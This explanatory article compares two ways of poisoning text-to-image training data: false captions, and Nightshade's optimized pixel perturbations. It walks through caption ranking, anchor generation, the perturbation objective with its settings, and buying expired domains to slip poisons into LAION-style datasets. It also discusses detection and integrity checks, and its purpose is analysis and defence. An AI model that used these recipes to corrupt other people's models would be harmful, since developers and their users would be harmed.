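# Mismatched-Caption Poisons and Optimized Feature-Space Poisons for Text-to-Image Models

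## How a bad image-caption pair changes a text-to-image model

A text-to-image model is a neural network that produces a picture from a written prompt. It learns to do this from pairs of images and captions, often hundreds of millions of them. Developers copy most of these pairs from the public web without checking each one. Data poisoning means deliberately inserting harmful examples into the training data. In prompt-specific poisoning, the attacker wants the trained model to produce the wrong picture for one ordinary word, so that a user who asks for a dog gets a cat. Here "dog" is the targeted concept (C), the word whose images the attacker wants to corrupt, and "cat" is the destination concept (A), what the model should draw instead.

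An attacker can make a bad image-caption pair in two ways. A mismatched-caption poison is an unaltered photograph of a cat with a caption about a dog. An optimized poison looks like a photograph of a dog and has a truthful caption about a dog, but a small computed change to its pixels, called the perturbation, gives it the features of a cat in a model's internal representation. *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling* (Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction using the common security terms, dirty-label for a false caption and clean-label for a true one. The best-known tool for making optimized poisons is Nightshade.

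An attacker can write a false caption with almost no effort, but perturbing an image requires computing time and a copy of a suitable model. Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on how many samples each poison needs, whether the effect transfers to a model with a different architecture, and whether a developer can find the poison before training on it.

This attack is easy to confuse with trigger backdoors and style protection. *BlackMirror* (Li, Xu et al., 2026) defines a backdoored model as one that behaves normally until a prompt contains the attacker's chosen trigger, whereas a model with a poisoned "dog" concept produces wrong images for anyone who types the ordinary word. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan et al., 2023) presents a tool for style protection, which alters an artist's own pictures so that a model trained on them fails to copy the artist's style.

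### Learning to remove noise

Most of the models at issue are latent diffusion models, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) and that led to Stable Diffusion. Training has two phases. In the first, developers jointly train an encoder, which compresses a picture into a much smaller block of numbers called the latent, and a decoder, which rebuilds the picture from it. With a reduction factor of 8 per side, a 512×512-pixel picture becomes a 64×64 grid. Compression removes fine detail that people barely notice but keeps the content of the scene. Developers need to complete this phase only once, because they then keep the encoder fixed and can reuse it for other models.

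The second phase teaches the model to connect pictures with words. For each image-caption pair, the training program runs the picture through the encoder and adds random noise to the resulting latent, while a text encoder turns the caption into numbers. The main network estimates the noise from the noisy latent and the encoded caption, and the program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the error slightly. After a very large number of these steps, the network can start from pure noise and remove it bit by bit, guided by a user's prompt, to produce a latent that matches the words. The decoder then turns that latent into a picture.

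The quantity that training minimizes, the loss, fits on one line:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{E}(x),\,y,\,\epsilon\sim\mathcal{N}(0,1),\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2\,\right]$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $\mathcal{E}$ is the image encoder, and $z = \mathcal{E}(x)$ is the clean latent. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn at random from a normal distribution. The step $t$ sets how much noise is added, and $z_t$ is the resulting noisy latent. The caption is $y$, and $\tau_\theta(y)$ is its encoded form. The network's estimate of the noise is $\epsilon_\theta$, where $\theta$ is the weights that training adjusts. The double bars with the raised 2 give the squared distance between the true noise and the estimate, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over image-caption pairs, noise draws and steps.

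Newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3.5, FLUX and Qwen-Image-2.1 use flow matching. Their networks predict the noise minus the clean latent instead of the noise alone, as *Rewriting Without a Rewriter* (Abdulrahman, Poupart and Kothawade, 2026) explains. The latent still comes from a fixed encoder and the caption still steers the prediction, so a bad pair enters training at the same point.

The picture affects the loss only through its latent, and the caption only through its encoded text. No term in the loss measures whether the two match. If the picture shows a cat and the caption reads "a dog on a sofa", the noise estimate with the smallest error is the one that leaves a cat when the noise is removed. The weight update therefore ties the word "dog" slightly more strongly to cat latents. Training on a correctly captioned photograph of a dog has the opposite effect.

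An optimized poison works through the same formula. A person sees a dog, but the diffusion network receives the image's latent instead of its pixels, and the perturbation has moved that latent toward those of cats. The optimized poison therefore depends on the encoder. A different encoder may turn the same pixels into an ordinary dog latent, while any working encoder should map an unaltered photograph of a cat to a cat latent.

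### Where the pairs come from

The best-documented source of training pairs is LAION-5B, an open dataset of 5.85 billion image-caption pairs. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (*LAION-5B*, 2022) built it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They searched the pages for images with ALT text, a description in the page's code that screen readers speak aloud and search engines index, and used that text as the caption. They dropped texts of fewer than five characters and image files smaller than 5 kilobytes, then filtered the remaining pairs by how well the caption fit the image. Every later model with documented captioning, from DALL-E 3 on, uses machine-written captions.

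They used CLIP for that, a model from OpenAI that Radford, Kim and colleagues introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, which output lists of numbers that can be compared directly. Its image encoder is separate from the one that produces latents for a diffusion model. Radford and colleagues trained the two encoders on 400 million image-text pairs from the web, in batches. A batch of $N$ pairs allows $N^2$ combinations of a picture with a text. Training raises the cosine similarity of the $N$ true combinations and lowers that of the $N^2-N$ false ones. The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The alignment score of a picture and its caption is the cosine similarity of their encoder outputs.

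Schuhmann and colleagues removed English pairs with an image-caption similarity score below 0.28 and pairs in other languages below 0.26, which eliminated about 90% of some 50 billion candidates. This filter might remove an unaltered picture of a cat captioned as a dog, but it is much less likely to remove a picture that looks like a dog and is captioned as one.

Many loosely matched pairs still pass such a filter. *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) found that, for famous people and art styles in LAION data, the person or style appears on average in only about 60% of the images whose captions mention it. Models trained on this data still work. According to *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023), large networks tolerate a lot of random label error but very little adversarial error. Accidental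 errors vary and partly cancel out, whereas an attacker can pair every bad "dog" caption with a picture of a cat.

The effect of bad pairs also depends on when they enter training. A developer who trains from scratch starts with random weights and builds every association from the full collection. In continued training, the developer updates a working model on newly collected pairs. Wu and colleagues cite the Stable Diffusion line, in which later models build on earlier ones, and warn that each round of retraining gives attackers another opportunity.

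Later training can also undo a poison. Models today are typically pretrained on web pairs, fine-tuned on curated pairs, and then trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences. In *The Alignment Illusion*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) poisoned Stable Diffusion 3.5 during fine-tuning so that prompts for a "joker" produced Donald Trump. They then ran reinforcement learning with clean data, and the effect gradually faded. However, their clean prompts were all about jokers, so the training directly targeted the poisoned word. A developer who does not know which word was poisoned would include it in the clean prompts only by chance.

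### What the attacker can do

The usual threat model (the assumptions about the attacker) is modest. Wu and colleagues assume the attacker has consumer-grade graphics hardware and can get a small number of images into the training data the developer downloads. The attacker cannot choose the training method, directly change the model's weights or remove anyone else's data.

Getting poisoned images into a training set is the easier part of an attack. Anyone can publish images with ALT text they choose and wait for a crawler, but a given developer may never collect them. Carlini and colleagues found a more reliable method. Datasets such as LAION-400M distribute lists of web addresses and captions rather than the images themselves, and some of those addresses are on expired domains. Anyone who buys one of these domains can choose which images people later download from it. The researchers calculated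 that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60.

A buyer of domains can change only the picture, because the caption is fixed in the list, but this does little to limit either poison. The attacker can find addresses with captions about dogs and serve pictures of cats or perturbed pictures of dogs. The alignment score on the list was computed from the original picture, so it can't reveal the swap unless the downloader recomputes it. Six of the ten datasets in the study have since adopted integrity checks, which expose a swap by comparing the downloaded file with a fingerprint of the original. As of 2023, Carlini and colleagues knew of no real poisoning of a web-scale dataset.

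For optimized poisons, the attacker also needs an image encoder on which to compute the perturbation. Wu and colleagues write that clean-label attacks need full access to the diffusion model, and they expect poisons computed for one model to have little effect on others. Duan and colleagues, however, list Nightshade among attacks that work without access to the training pipeline. Both descriptions can be true if the victim builds on an openly published model, because the attacker can download the same encoder without access to the victim's training pipeline. If the victim's model is closed, the attacker has to use an open surrogate model in place of the victim's and hope that the two encoders are similar enough.

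### Why a few hundred pairs can matter

The first version of Stable Diffusion was trained on LAION-Aesthetic, a subset of LAION-5B. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) describes this subset as 600 million English pairs whose images a small model rated 5 or higher on a ten-point scale of visual appeal. Five hundred poisons for "dog" would be fewer than one in a million of these pairs, but they compete mainly with the pairs for "dog", since unrelated pairs do little to counter them. "Dog" accounts for only about 0.1% of LAION-Aesthetic, or roughly 600,000 pairs. Many concepts are far rarer. Some of the celebrities that Verma and colleagues checked had a few hundred images in the training data, and one had only three images.

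This argument is not enough on its own for a word as common as "dog". A model that reproduced its training data faithfully would draw a cat for "dog" about as often as cats appear under dog captions. With 500 mismatched pairs against 600,000 correctly captioned ones, that is less than once in a thousand prompts. The proportion can be much higher in continued training. If an update uses 100,000 new pairs and dogs again make up 0.1% of them, there are only 100 correct dog pairs, and the same 500 poisons outnumber them five to one. The earlier training still has some effect, since the model starts the update with a good idea of what a dog looks like. An attacker who cannot count on such a small update must choose a rarer word, add more poisons or make each poison more effective. Optimization is meant to do the last of these.

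Some independent evidence shows that a few hundred images are enough to teach a large model a face or an art style. Verma and colleagues sorted people and art styles by how often they occur in the training data of three Stable Diffusion models, then generated 1,000 images for each. The results became recognizable at between 200 and 600 training images, in models trained on billions of pairs. They did not train new models to test this, and their estimate assumes that every image of a concept contributes equally to learning it. The estimate also applies to faces and styles learned from scratch, whereas a poisoner has to replace a concept the model already knows, such as "dog".

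## How each poison is made

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) introduced both standard recipes in *Nightshade*. They first tried a simple attack with false captions and found that it worked, then designed the optimized attack to need fewer samples and to escape notice. Shan's doctoral dissertation, *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem* (2025), repeats both recipes with the same settings.

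### False captions on unaltered images

To make mismatched-caption poisons, the attacker picks a destination concept A that is unrelated to C. The attacker collects captions that contain the word C and discards any that also mention A. The attacker then finds pictures that clearly show A and contain no trace of C, and pairs each caption with one of them. In the paper's example, captions such as "Dog digital art" are paired with ordinary pictures of cats.

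The two exclusions remove pairs that would weaken the attack. With the caption "a dog chasing a cat", training could match the cat in the picture to the word "cat" and leave the model's association for "dog" mostly unchanged. A cat picture with a dog in the background would be worse, because it would give the model a correct example of "dog".

Visitors to a web page are unlikely to notice a false caption in the ALT text because, as Shan points out, browsers show ALT text only when a picture fails to load. The false caption might cause some search engines to index the page wrongly.

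A mismatched-caption poison can use any caption that contains "dog", even one that is mostly about a birthday party, and any image of a cat, whether it is a pencil drawing, a close-up or a small shape on a distant roof. Five hundred such poisons all pair the word "dog" with a cat but differ in almost everything else. Nightshade's first two steps reduce this variation.

### Nightshade's captions and anchor images

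Nightshade starts from natural pairs, which are real pictures of C with their original web captions. The attacker also needs an open text-to-image model, which supplies a text encoder, an image encoder and a way to generate pictures.

The attacker first chooses captions. They run every caption in the collection, and the word C alone, through the text encoder and rank the captions by their cosine similarity to C. If C is "dog", a caption mostly about a dog should rank above one that mentions a dog among several other things. The attacker then draws one caption for each poison from the top 5,000. Shan and colleagues make this draw random so that a defender who knows the method can't reproduce the same list.

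The reported settings make it unclear how much this ranking affected the experiments. The natural pairs came from the part of LAION-5B outside LAION-Aesthetic, so that the models under attack were unlikely to have been trained on them. The paper gives the size of this pool as 5,000, so keeping the top 5,000 would remove nothing. The pool also can't be a random sample of the whole dataset, because at a frequency of 0.1% it would contain only about five pairs for "dog". Perhaps the researchers collected 5,000 pairs for each concept, or one of the two figures is an error. If both figures are right, the poisons in the experiments carried ordinary captions about C, and the ranking had no effect on the results.

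According to the University of Chicago's *Nightshade* code release, a user should collect more than 500 image-caption pairs for the concept, and the program selects 100 of them. A user without captions can generate them with a captioning model or caption every picture "a photo of X".

In the second step, the attacker generates a new anchor image for each poison. The prompt is "a photo of" followed by A if A is an object, and "a painting in style of" followed by A if it is an art style. Photographs of cats from the web would also have cat features, but they vary widely. A picture the model generates for "a photo of cat" is close to a typical cat for that model, so the poisons all push the word "dog" in roughly the same direction. Shan and colleagues contrast this with clean data, where the pictures for one word vary so much that the weight updates partly interfere with one another.

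### The perturbation

For each chosen caption, the attacker takes the natural picture that came with it and changes its pixels so that the image encoder's output approaches that of an anchor. With the symbols fitted to the terms used here, the objective is

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert F(x_C+\delta)-F(x_A)\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \alpha\cdot\max\big(\mathrm{LPIPS}(x_C+\delta,\,x_C)-p,\;0\big)$$

Here $x_C$ is the natural picture of a dog, $x_A$ is the anchor image of a cat, and $\delta$ is the perturbation, a list with one change for each color value of each pixel. $F$ is the image encoder of the attacker's model. If the victim trains a latent diffusion model with the same encoder, $F$ is the $\mathcal{E}$ in the training loss.

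The first term is the squared distance between the features of the perturbed dog and those of the cat. With this term alone, the easiest solution would be to turn the dog picture into the cat picture. The second term prevents this. LPIPS measures how different two pictures look, and $p$ is the perturbation budget. The second term is zero while the visible difference is within the budget. Beyond that, it grows in proportion to the excess, at a rate set by $\alpha$.

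This is the penalty method, which replaces a strict limit with a penalty for exceeding it. Shrinking a perturbation that is already below the budget doesn't reduce the penalty, so the result tends to use the whole budget. The result can also slightly exceed the budget if $\alpha$ is too low.

Shan and colleagues minimized this sum with 500 steps of Adam, a standard form of gradient descent. In each step, the program runs the perturbed picture through the encoder, calculates how a small change in each pixel would affect the sum, and adjusts the pixels slightly. The encoder's weights, which ordinary training would change, stay fixed.

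The researchers cropped the pictures to 512×512 pixels, then used a budget of $p = 0.07$. One poison took an average of 94 seconds on a Titan RTX, a high-end consumer graphics card. At that rate, 100 poisons take a little over two and a half hours and 1,000 take about 26 hours, so anyone who has such a card would spend little to make them. For each targeted concept, the researchers picked A at random from the same list of 91 common objects or 30 art styles, without looking for pairs that would be easy to confuse.

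The objective includes neither the caption nor the diffusion network, so the perturbation would be the same if the caption were in another language or the victim's training run were ten times longer. An "optimized" poison is therefore optimal, at best, in how close its features are to the anchor's. The attacker hopes that this closeness will produce the intended effect on the trained model.

The poisoned image's features may also not get very close to the target's. Shan and colleagues explain in the Glaze paper why the encoder of a text-to-image model is hard to mislead. A face recognition network only has to tell people apart, so its features mostly describe identity. A text-to-image model has to rebuild the whole picture from its features, so those features also record where objects are, what colors they have and how the artist painted them. Shifting all of these features by a given distance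 takes a larger visible change to the image. Fawkes and LowKey, two earlier tools that protect photographs from face recognition, did poorly at preventing style mimicry even with highly visible perturbations.

Glaze avoids this by making a copy of the artist's own picture in another style, such as a Van Gogh oil painting, and using the copy as the anchor. Because the two pictures have the same content, almost all of the perturbation budget goes to style. The rest of the calculation is nearly identical to Nightshade's, with the same form of penalty and the same 500 steps. It took an average of 1.2 minutes per picture on the same graphics card.

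Nightshade's anchor is a different picture, with its own background, lighting and pose, and the distance in the first term counts all of these along with the animal. Some of the perturbation budget must therefore be used to change the background, for example from a lawn toward a living room. The procedure also sets no minimum for feature similarity, so the attacker uses whatever image the optimization has produced after 500 steps. The finished poison's latent lies somewhere between those of the dog photograph and the anchor, whereas an unaltered picture of a cat already has the features of a cat.

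### What the LPIPS budget measures

Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) introduced LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor guide to what people see. For example, blurring a photograph changes each pixel only slightly, but people easily see the difference.

Their measure compares what happens inside a neural network when it processes each of the two pictures. The network can be one that other researchers trained to recognize objects, such as AlexNet or VGG. At each of several layers, the network produces a grid of positions with a list of numbers, the activations, at each position. The distance between a picture $x$ and an altered version $x_0$ is

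$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_{l}\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\lVert w_l\odot(\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}-\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw})\big\rVert_2^2$$

The activations of layer $l$ at position $(h,w)$ form a vector, which is scaled to length 1 and written $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{hw}$ for the original picture and $\hat{y}^{\,l}_{0hw}$ for the altered one. The formula subtracts one vector from the other and multiplies each entry of the difference by the matching weight in $w_l$ (the symbol $\odot$). It then squares the entries and adds them up, averages these sums over the $H_l \times W_l$ positions of the layer, and adds the averages for all layers. The result is the distance between the two pictures, which is zero if they are identical.

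The weights are based on human judgments. Zhang and colleagues collected 484,000 of them, most from a task in which a person saw a small patch of a picture with two distorted versions and picked the version closer to the original. They then chose the weights that best reproduced these answers. For VGG, this meant fitting 1,472 weights and leaving the network itself unchanged.

The improvement over older measures is moderate. People disagree about such comparisons, and a typical person would match the others' answers 73.9% of the time. Plain pixel distance scored 63.2%, while three object-recognition networks scored between 67.0% and 68.9% before their weights were fitted. Fitting the weights raised the scores slightly.

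A budget of 0.07 therefore limits estimated visibility, and people may still notice the change. Zhang and colleagues showed people 64×64-pixel patches with distortions such as noise, blur, color shifts, compression and the typical errors of image-processing networks. They did not include perturbations computed to shift another encoder's features. Tests of Glaze offer some reassurance, since Shan and colleagues report that over 92% of the 1,156 artists who took part found the perturbations small enough not to disrupt the value of their art. However, the artists became less willing to post the altered pictures as the budget rose, and Glaze's perturbations only have to change the style.

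The poisons people can make with the public tools differ from those in the paper. The research code limits the largest change to any single color value and doesn't use LPIPS. The University of Chicago team describes the results as more stable but more visible. A researcher who finds that poisons made with this code are easy to see has tested a somewhat different attack from the paper's.

Artists can use a separate desktop app, which Shan, Passananti and Wu released in January 2024 and extended to the graphics processors of Apple computers that April (*Download Nightshade*, 2024). The app does use LPIPS. It works out C from the user's picture and chooses A automatically. Because users start with one picture rather than thousands of captions to rank, they mostly skip the first step of the published recipe. The app perturbs the picture, and the poison's caption is whatever caption the picture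 later has on the web.

### Where the perturbation comes from

Altering a correctly labeled picture so that its features match another picture's is a method older than text-to-image models. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) used this method, which they called a feature collision, against image classifiers, which assign labels to pictures. The attacker alters a picture of a dog, labeled "dog", so that its features match those of one particular picture of a fish. A classifier trained on the altered picture then labels the fish picture "dog".

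Their objective has the same two parts as Nightshade's:

$$\min_{x}\; \lVert f(x)-f(x_A)\rVert_2^2+\beta\,\lVert x-x_C\rVert_2^2$$

Here $f$ gives the activations just before the classifier's last layer, $x_C$ is the original dog picture, and $x_A$ is the fish picture. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the formula penalizes visible change. The penalty uses ordinary pixel distance and applies to any change, however small.

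Both attacks also create the same association between C and A, which leads a classifier to label a picture of A with the word C and a text-to-image model to generate a picture of A when prompted with C.

In their main experiment, Shafahi and colleagues retrained only the last layer of the InceptionV3 network to tell dogs from fish, using about 1,800 training images plus a single poison. They repeated this 1,099 times with a different target picture each time, and the target was always misclassified. Accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. Retraining with the poison rotated the layer's dividing line between dogs and fish by an average of 23 degrees to put the poison on the dog side, and the nearby target picture of a fish ended up on that side too. The attack could succeed every time partly because the layer had more adjustable weights than there were training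 images, so it could fit every example, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues do not expect a perfect success rate in general.

The attack became much harder when the researchers retrained every layer of a small network. A single poison failed because its features had matched those of the picture under attack only through flaws in the network's early layers, which training corrected. The poison's features moved back among those of its own class, and the picture under attack kept its correct label. To succeed, the researchers needed many poisons made from different starting pictures, each with a faint copy of the picture under attack blended in. Fifty such poisons, with the copy at up to 30% opacity, got a bird labeled as a dog about 60% of the time. Tests that left out the optimization, the blending or the variety of starting pictures failed.

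A latent diffusion model is closer to the easy case in one respect. Its developers keep the image encoder fixed while they train the diffusion network, so training can't correct the flaws that the perturbation exploits. But the diffusion network is very large, rather than a single layer, and could in principle learn to tell the latent of a perturbed dog image from that of a real cat image, and tie the word "dog" to the perturbed latents only.

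Feature collisions also require the attacker to have the victim's own network. Zhu (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, addressed this weakness with an attack called Convex Polytope. The attacker computes a group of poisons on several substitute networks at once, so that the poisons surround the targeted picture in each network's feature space. If a linear classifier gives every poison the same label, it must give every point between them that label too. The attacker hopes the picture will also lie inside or near the group in the feature space of a network they have never seen.

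Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, noticed that this calculation has no reason to continue once the picture is barely inside the group, where a small difference between networks can push it out again. Their version puts the picture at the center. For $k$ poisons $x_1,\dots,x_k$ and $m$ substitute networks $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_m$, the attacker minimizes

$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{\big\lVert \phi_i(x_A)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\phi_i(x_j)\big\rVert^2}{\lVert \phi_i(x_A)\rVert^2}$$

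while keeping every change to a color value below a fixed limit. The average of the poisons' features has to match the features of $x_A$, and no single poison has to match them alone. This also makes the calculation simpler. With 18 substitute networks and five poisons, it took 47 minutes against 1,002 for Convex Polytope.

The experiments used small pictures from a standard dataset, with ships altered to make a classifier label a frog as a ship. The attack succeeded 28% of the time with three poisons and 58% of the time with ten. Raising the limit on pixel changes from 0.01 to 0.03 increased the success rate from 4.5% to 33%, but raising it from 0.05 to 0.3 added just three percentage points. When the substitute networks shared no training pictures with the victim's network, the success rate fell to between 20% and 25%, and the centering hardly improved on Convex Polytope.

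Aghakhani and colleagues also moved toward attacking a concept instead of a single picture. They replaced $\phi_i(x_A)$ with its average over several photographs of the same car from different angles. Using five photographs instead of one raised the attack's success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points with the same number of poisons.

Nightshade has to affect every picture a model draws for a word, so it uses many anchors, one for each poison. Each poison imitates its anchor through one encoder, as in Poison Frogs, rather than using the group calculation. The attacker relies on different diffusion models having similar enough features.

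Feature collision also has a known theoretical shortcoming. *MetaPoison* (2020) classes it as a heuristic, in contrast to a bilevel method, in which the attacker searches for images that will cause the desired error in a model trained on them. The paper's approximation of that search produced the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. Nightshade uses the heuristic, so the time needed to make a poison does not depend on how much computation it takes to train the victim's model. A search that had to simulate training a text-to-image model would take far longer than Nightshade's 94 seconds per picture.

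### Three changes, two of them available to both recipes

Nightshade differs from the mismatched-caption recipe in its captions, the source of its images of A, and the perturbation. Only the perturbation is specific to optimized poisons. When A is "cat", an attacker making mismatched-caption poisons can also rank captions by their similarity to C, put the closest matches on pictures of cats, and generate those pictures with the prompt "a photo of cat" instead of collecting them from the web.

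Shan and colleagues start with this design. They pair focused captions about C with generated, typical pictures of A, and they present both choices as ways to make each poison more potent. But they note that a person or an automatic check of captions against images would easily spot the mismatch, so they add the perturbation to hide the poison while keeping the same effect. The perturbation hides the mismatch, though a detector such as *LightShed* can look for the perturbation itself.

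The designers' reasoning implies that the extra potency comes from the captions and the anchors. The perturbation could even make the poison less potent than the anchor itself would be, because the features of a perturbed dog image only approach the anchor's. Consistent with this, a poison built with Glaze's perturbation method was only about as potent as a simple mismatched pair. A fair test of what the perturbation adds would compare Nightshade with the intermediate design as well as with carelessly chosen cat pictures and dog captions.

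| Part of the recipe | Mismatched-caption poison | Optimized poison (Nightshade) | Can a mismatched pair use the change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | Any caption that contains C and does not mention A | A caption that the text encoder places close to C, drawn at random from the 5,000 closest | Yes |
| Source of the images of A | Any unaltered pictures of A with no trace of C | Typical pictures of A from an open model, which serve as anchors | Yes, with the anchor itself as the training image |
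| Perturbation | None | A natural picture of C, altered within an LPIPS budget of 0.07 so that its features approach the anchor's | No, because the visible picture would then match the caption |

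## What theory says optimization can and cannot add

Shan and colleagues argue that Nightshade is extra potent because its poisons are more consistent than ordinary training pairs, which vary so much that a model learns slowly from them. Captions containing the word "dog" might accompany a puppy on a beach, a bronze statue or a cartoon. Each pair produces a gradient, the direction in which training changes the weights, and gradients from varied pairs partly cancel because they point in different directions. Poisons that combine captions focused on "dog" with typical pictures of cats should produce gradients that point in similar directions, so a few poisons could overcome many clean pairs.

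### How much uniformity could save

A toy calculation shows how large the saving could be. It is an illustration and does not describe a real training run. Suppose each poison moves the model toward drawing a cat for "dog" by $\mu$ on average, and single updates scatter around that average with standard deviation $\sigma$. The average of $n$ independent updates then has a scatter of only $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the attack works once the average update exceeds this scatter by a fixed factor $k$, the attacker needs

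$$\mu \ge \frac{k\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \left(\frac{k\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2$$

With $\mu=1$, $\sigma=10$ and $k=3$, that is 900 poisons. Halving the spread to 5 cuts the number to a quarter, or 225. A tenfold reduction in poisons requires reducing the spread by a factor of only about 3.2.

But the attacker can't remove all of the scatter. Each time training uses a latent, it adds fresh random noise at a random step, so even a single poison produces a different gradient on each pass. Suppose that differences among the poisons account for 64 of a total variance of 100, and the random draws for the other 36. Halving the spread from those differences leaves a variance of 16 + 36 = 52, and the attacker needs 468 poisons instead of 225. Even with identical poisons, the attacker would need 324.

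The toy model also leaves out the clean pairs, which push the other way. If $n_P$ poisons each push by $\mu_P$ toward cats and $n_C$ clean pairs each push by $\mu_C$ toward dogs, the net push is toward cats when $n_P\mu_P > n_C\mu_C$. This condition does not depend on the scatter, and it makes the number of poisons needed grow in proportion to $n_C$. If the poisons only had to stand out from the random scatter of the clean updates, the number would grow with the square root of $n_C$. Shan and colleagues found linear growth when they added clean data, which favors the first condition. Their attacks succeeded with about 2% as many poisons as related clean pairs, so under that condition one poison pushes at least fifty times as hard as one clean pair.

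Uniformity could account for part of that ratio, because gradients of equal length have a larger component in their shared direction when they agree. The size of the error could also matter. A model that already draws dogs well makes only small errors on clean dog pairs, so these pairs barely change its weights until the poison takes effect. A cat latent with a dog caption causes a large error from the start, which would make any mismatched pair potent, even one assembled carelessly.

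The variance argument is also mostly about how fast a model learns, rather than what it eventually learns. With 2% poison, a model that reproduced its training data would draw a cat for about one "dog" prompt in fifty, however uniform the poisons were. Shan and colleagues required a success rate above 90%. The comparison is rough because their clean pairs include those for related words such as "puppy", so the poisoned share for "dog" alone would be higher. Still, the argument only works if training stops well before the model fits its data, or if the model departs from the data in some other way.

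The main experiments in the Nightshade paper compare the complete recipe with the simple attack, so they don't isolate how much of the saving comes from uniformity. In the same paper, mismatched captions corrupted art styles more easily than objects, probably because a style fills the whole picture and an object only part of it. A generated "photo of cat" may therefore have an advantage besides low variance, since the cat is likely to fill more of the picture than in an average web photograph.

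### When both poisons are the same training example

The perturbation has a different effect, because a latent diffusion model's training loss depends on a picture only through its latent. Suppose an attacker finds a perturbation that works perfectly, so that

$$\mathcal{E}(x_C+\delta)=\mathcal{E}(x_A)$$

where $x_C+\delta$ is the perturbed dog and $x_A$ is the anchor cat. Now give both pictures the same caption about a dog. For any noise $\epsilon$ and step $t$, both produce the same noisy latent $z_t$. The network therefore makes the same estimate for both, with the same error, and training computes the same gradient:

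$$\nabla_\theta\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,\,t,\,\tau_\theta(y))\rVert_2^2$$

Two hypothetical training runs have the same starting weights, clean data and random draws. One uses the perturbed dog images, and the other uses the anchor cat images with the dog captions. The weights are the same after the first update and therefore after every later one, so both runs produce the same model.

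Anchor images of cats with dog captions are mismatched-caption poisons. A perturbation that exactly matches an anchor's features therefore can't reduce the number of poison samples needed compared with using the anchor itself, and only conceals the poison. The same reasoning applies to flow matching.

The result rests on three assumptions:

- **The victim trains a latent model with a fixed encoder.** A model that removes noise directly from pixels would receive a picture of a dog with a faint pattern on it.
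- **The attacker has the right encoder.** According to Ding, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, all 1.x versions of Stable Diffusion share one encoder and the 2.x versions keep it, but the developers of SDXL trained a new one. A perturbation computed on version 1.5 should therefore carry over to version 2.1, with no such guarantee for SDXL.
- **The match is exact.** The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each latent, from which the training program draws a sample, so both have to match. The program also has to feed the encoder the same pixels that the attacker optimized, without cropping or compressing them differently.

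The limit applies to perturbations that imitate an anchor, as Nightshade's do. A bilevel search like MetaPoison's could in principle find a latent that shifts the model more than any ordinary cat picture would. But an attacker who doesn't need to hide the poison could run the same search without keeping the picture looking like a dog, and would have more freedom to find a potent image.

Glaze's perturbation method needed about 800 poisons to succeed. This poor result is consistent with the reasoning above, but it is weak evidence because Glaze uses a different kind of anchor.

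### When the match is only approximate

In practice, the visibility budget keeps the latent of a perturbed dog some distance from the anchor's. Suppose the latent lies a fraction $s$ of the way from the original dog to the cat:

$$z_P = z_C + s\,(z_A-z_C)$$

When a latent is very noisy, the network can recover little of the original picture from it. The estimate with the smallest squared error is then roughly the average of all latents paired with the caption. Each poison shifts this average toward the cat only $s$ times as far as the anchor would. At $s=0.8$, the attacker needs 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as many poisons to match the anchor's effect.

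Real latents are unlikely to lie exactly on the line between dog and cat, so part of the change will point in a direction that belongs to neither animal. This part could produce visual artifacts, or raise the training loss without moving "dog" closer to "cat". It could also let the network tell poisoned latents from those of real cats. An approximate match should therefore usually make a poison less potent than its anchor.

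The effect of the leftover depends on the noise level. The noisy latent is

$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from 1 to 0 as the step $t$ increases. The difference between the noisy latents of the poison and the anchor is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,(z_P-z_A)$, which shrinks as the noise grows. The network can therefore detect a small leftover mainly at low noise levels.

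*When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies the noise levels at which perturbations act. Textual inversion personalizes a model without changing its weights. A user supplies a few pictures of an object, and training finds an embedding, a list of numbers that works like a new word for the object. A poison in this setting stops the new word from capturing the object.

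The researchers explain that the network learns little from such training at either extreme of noise. At the highest noise level, it only has to return its input, so there is almost no error to learn from. With no noise at all, the input contains no information about $\epsilon$, and the best guess is zero whatever the caption. Most learning happens at low to middle noise levels, and perturbations meant to raise the loss also act there. In a test on 1,000 images, they raised the loss at those levels but left it unchanged at high ones.

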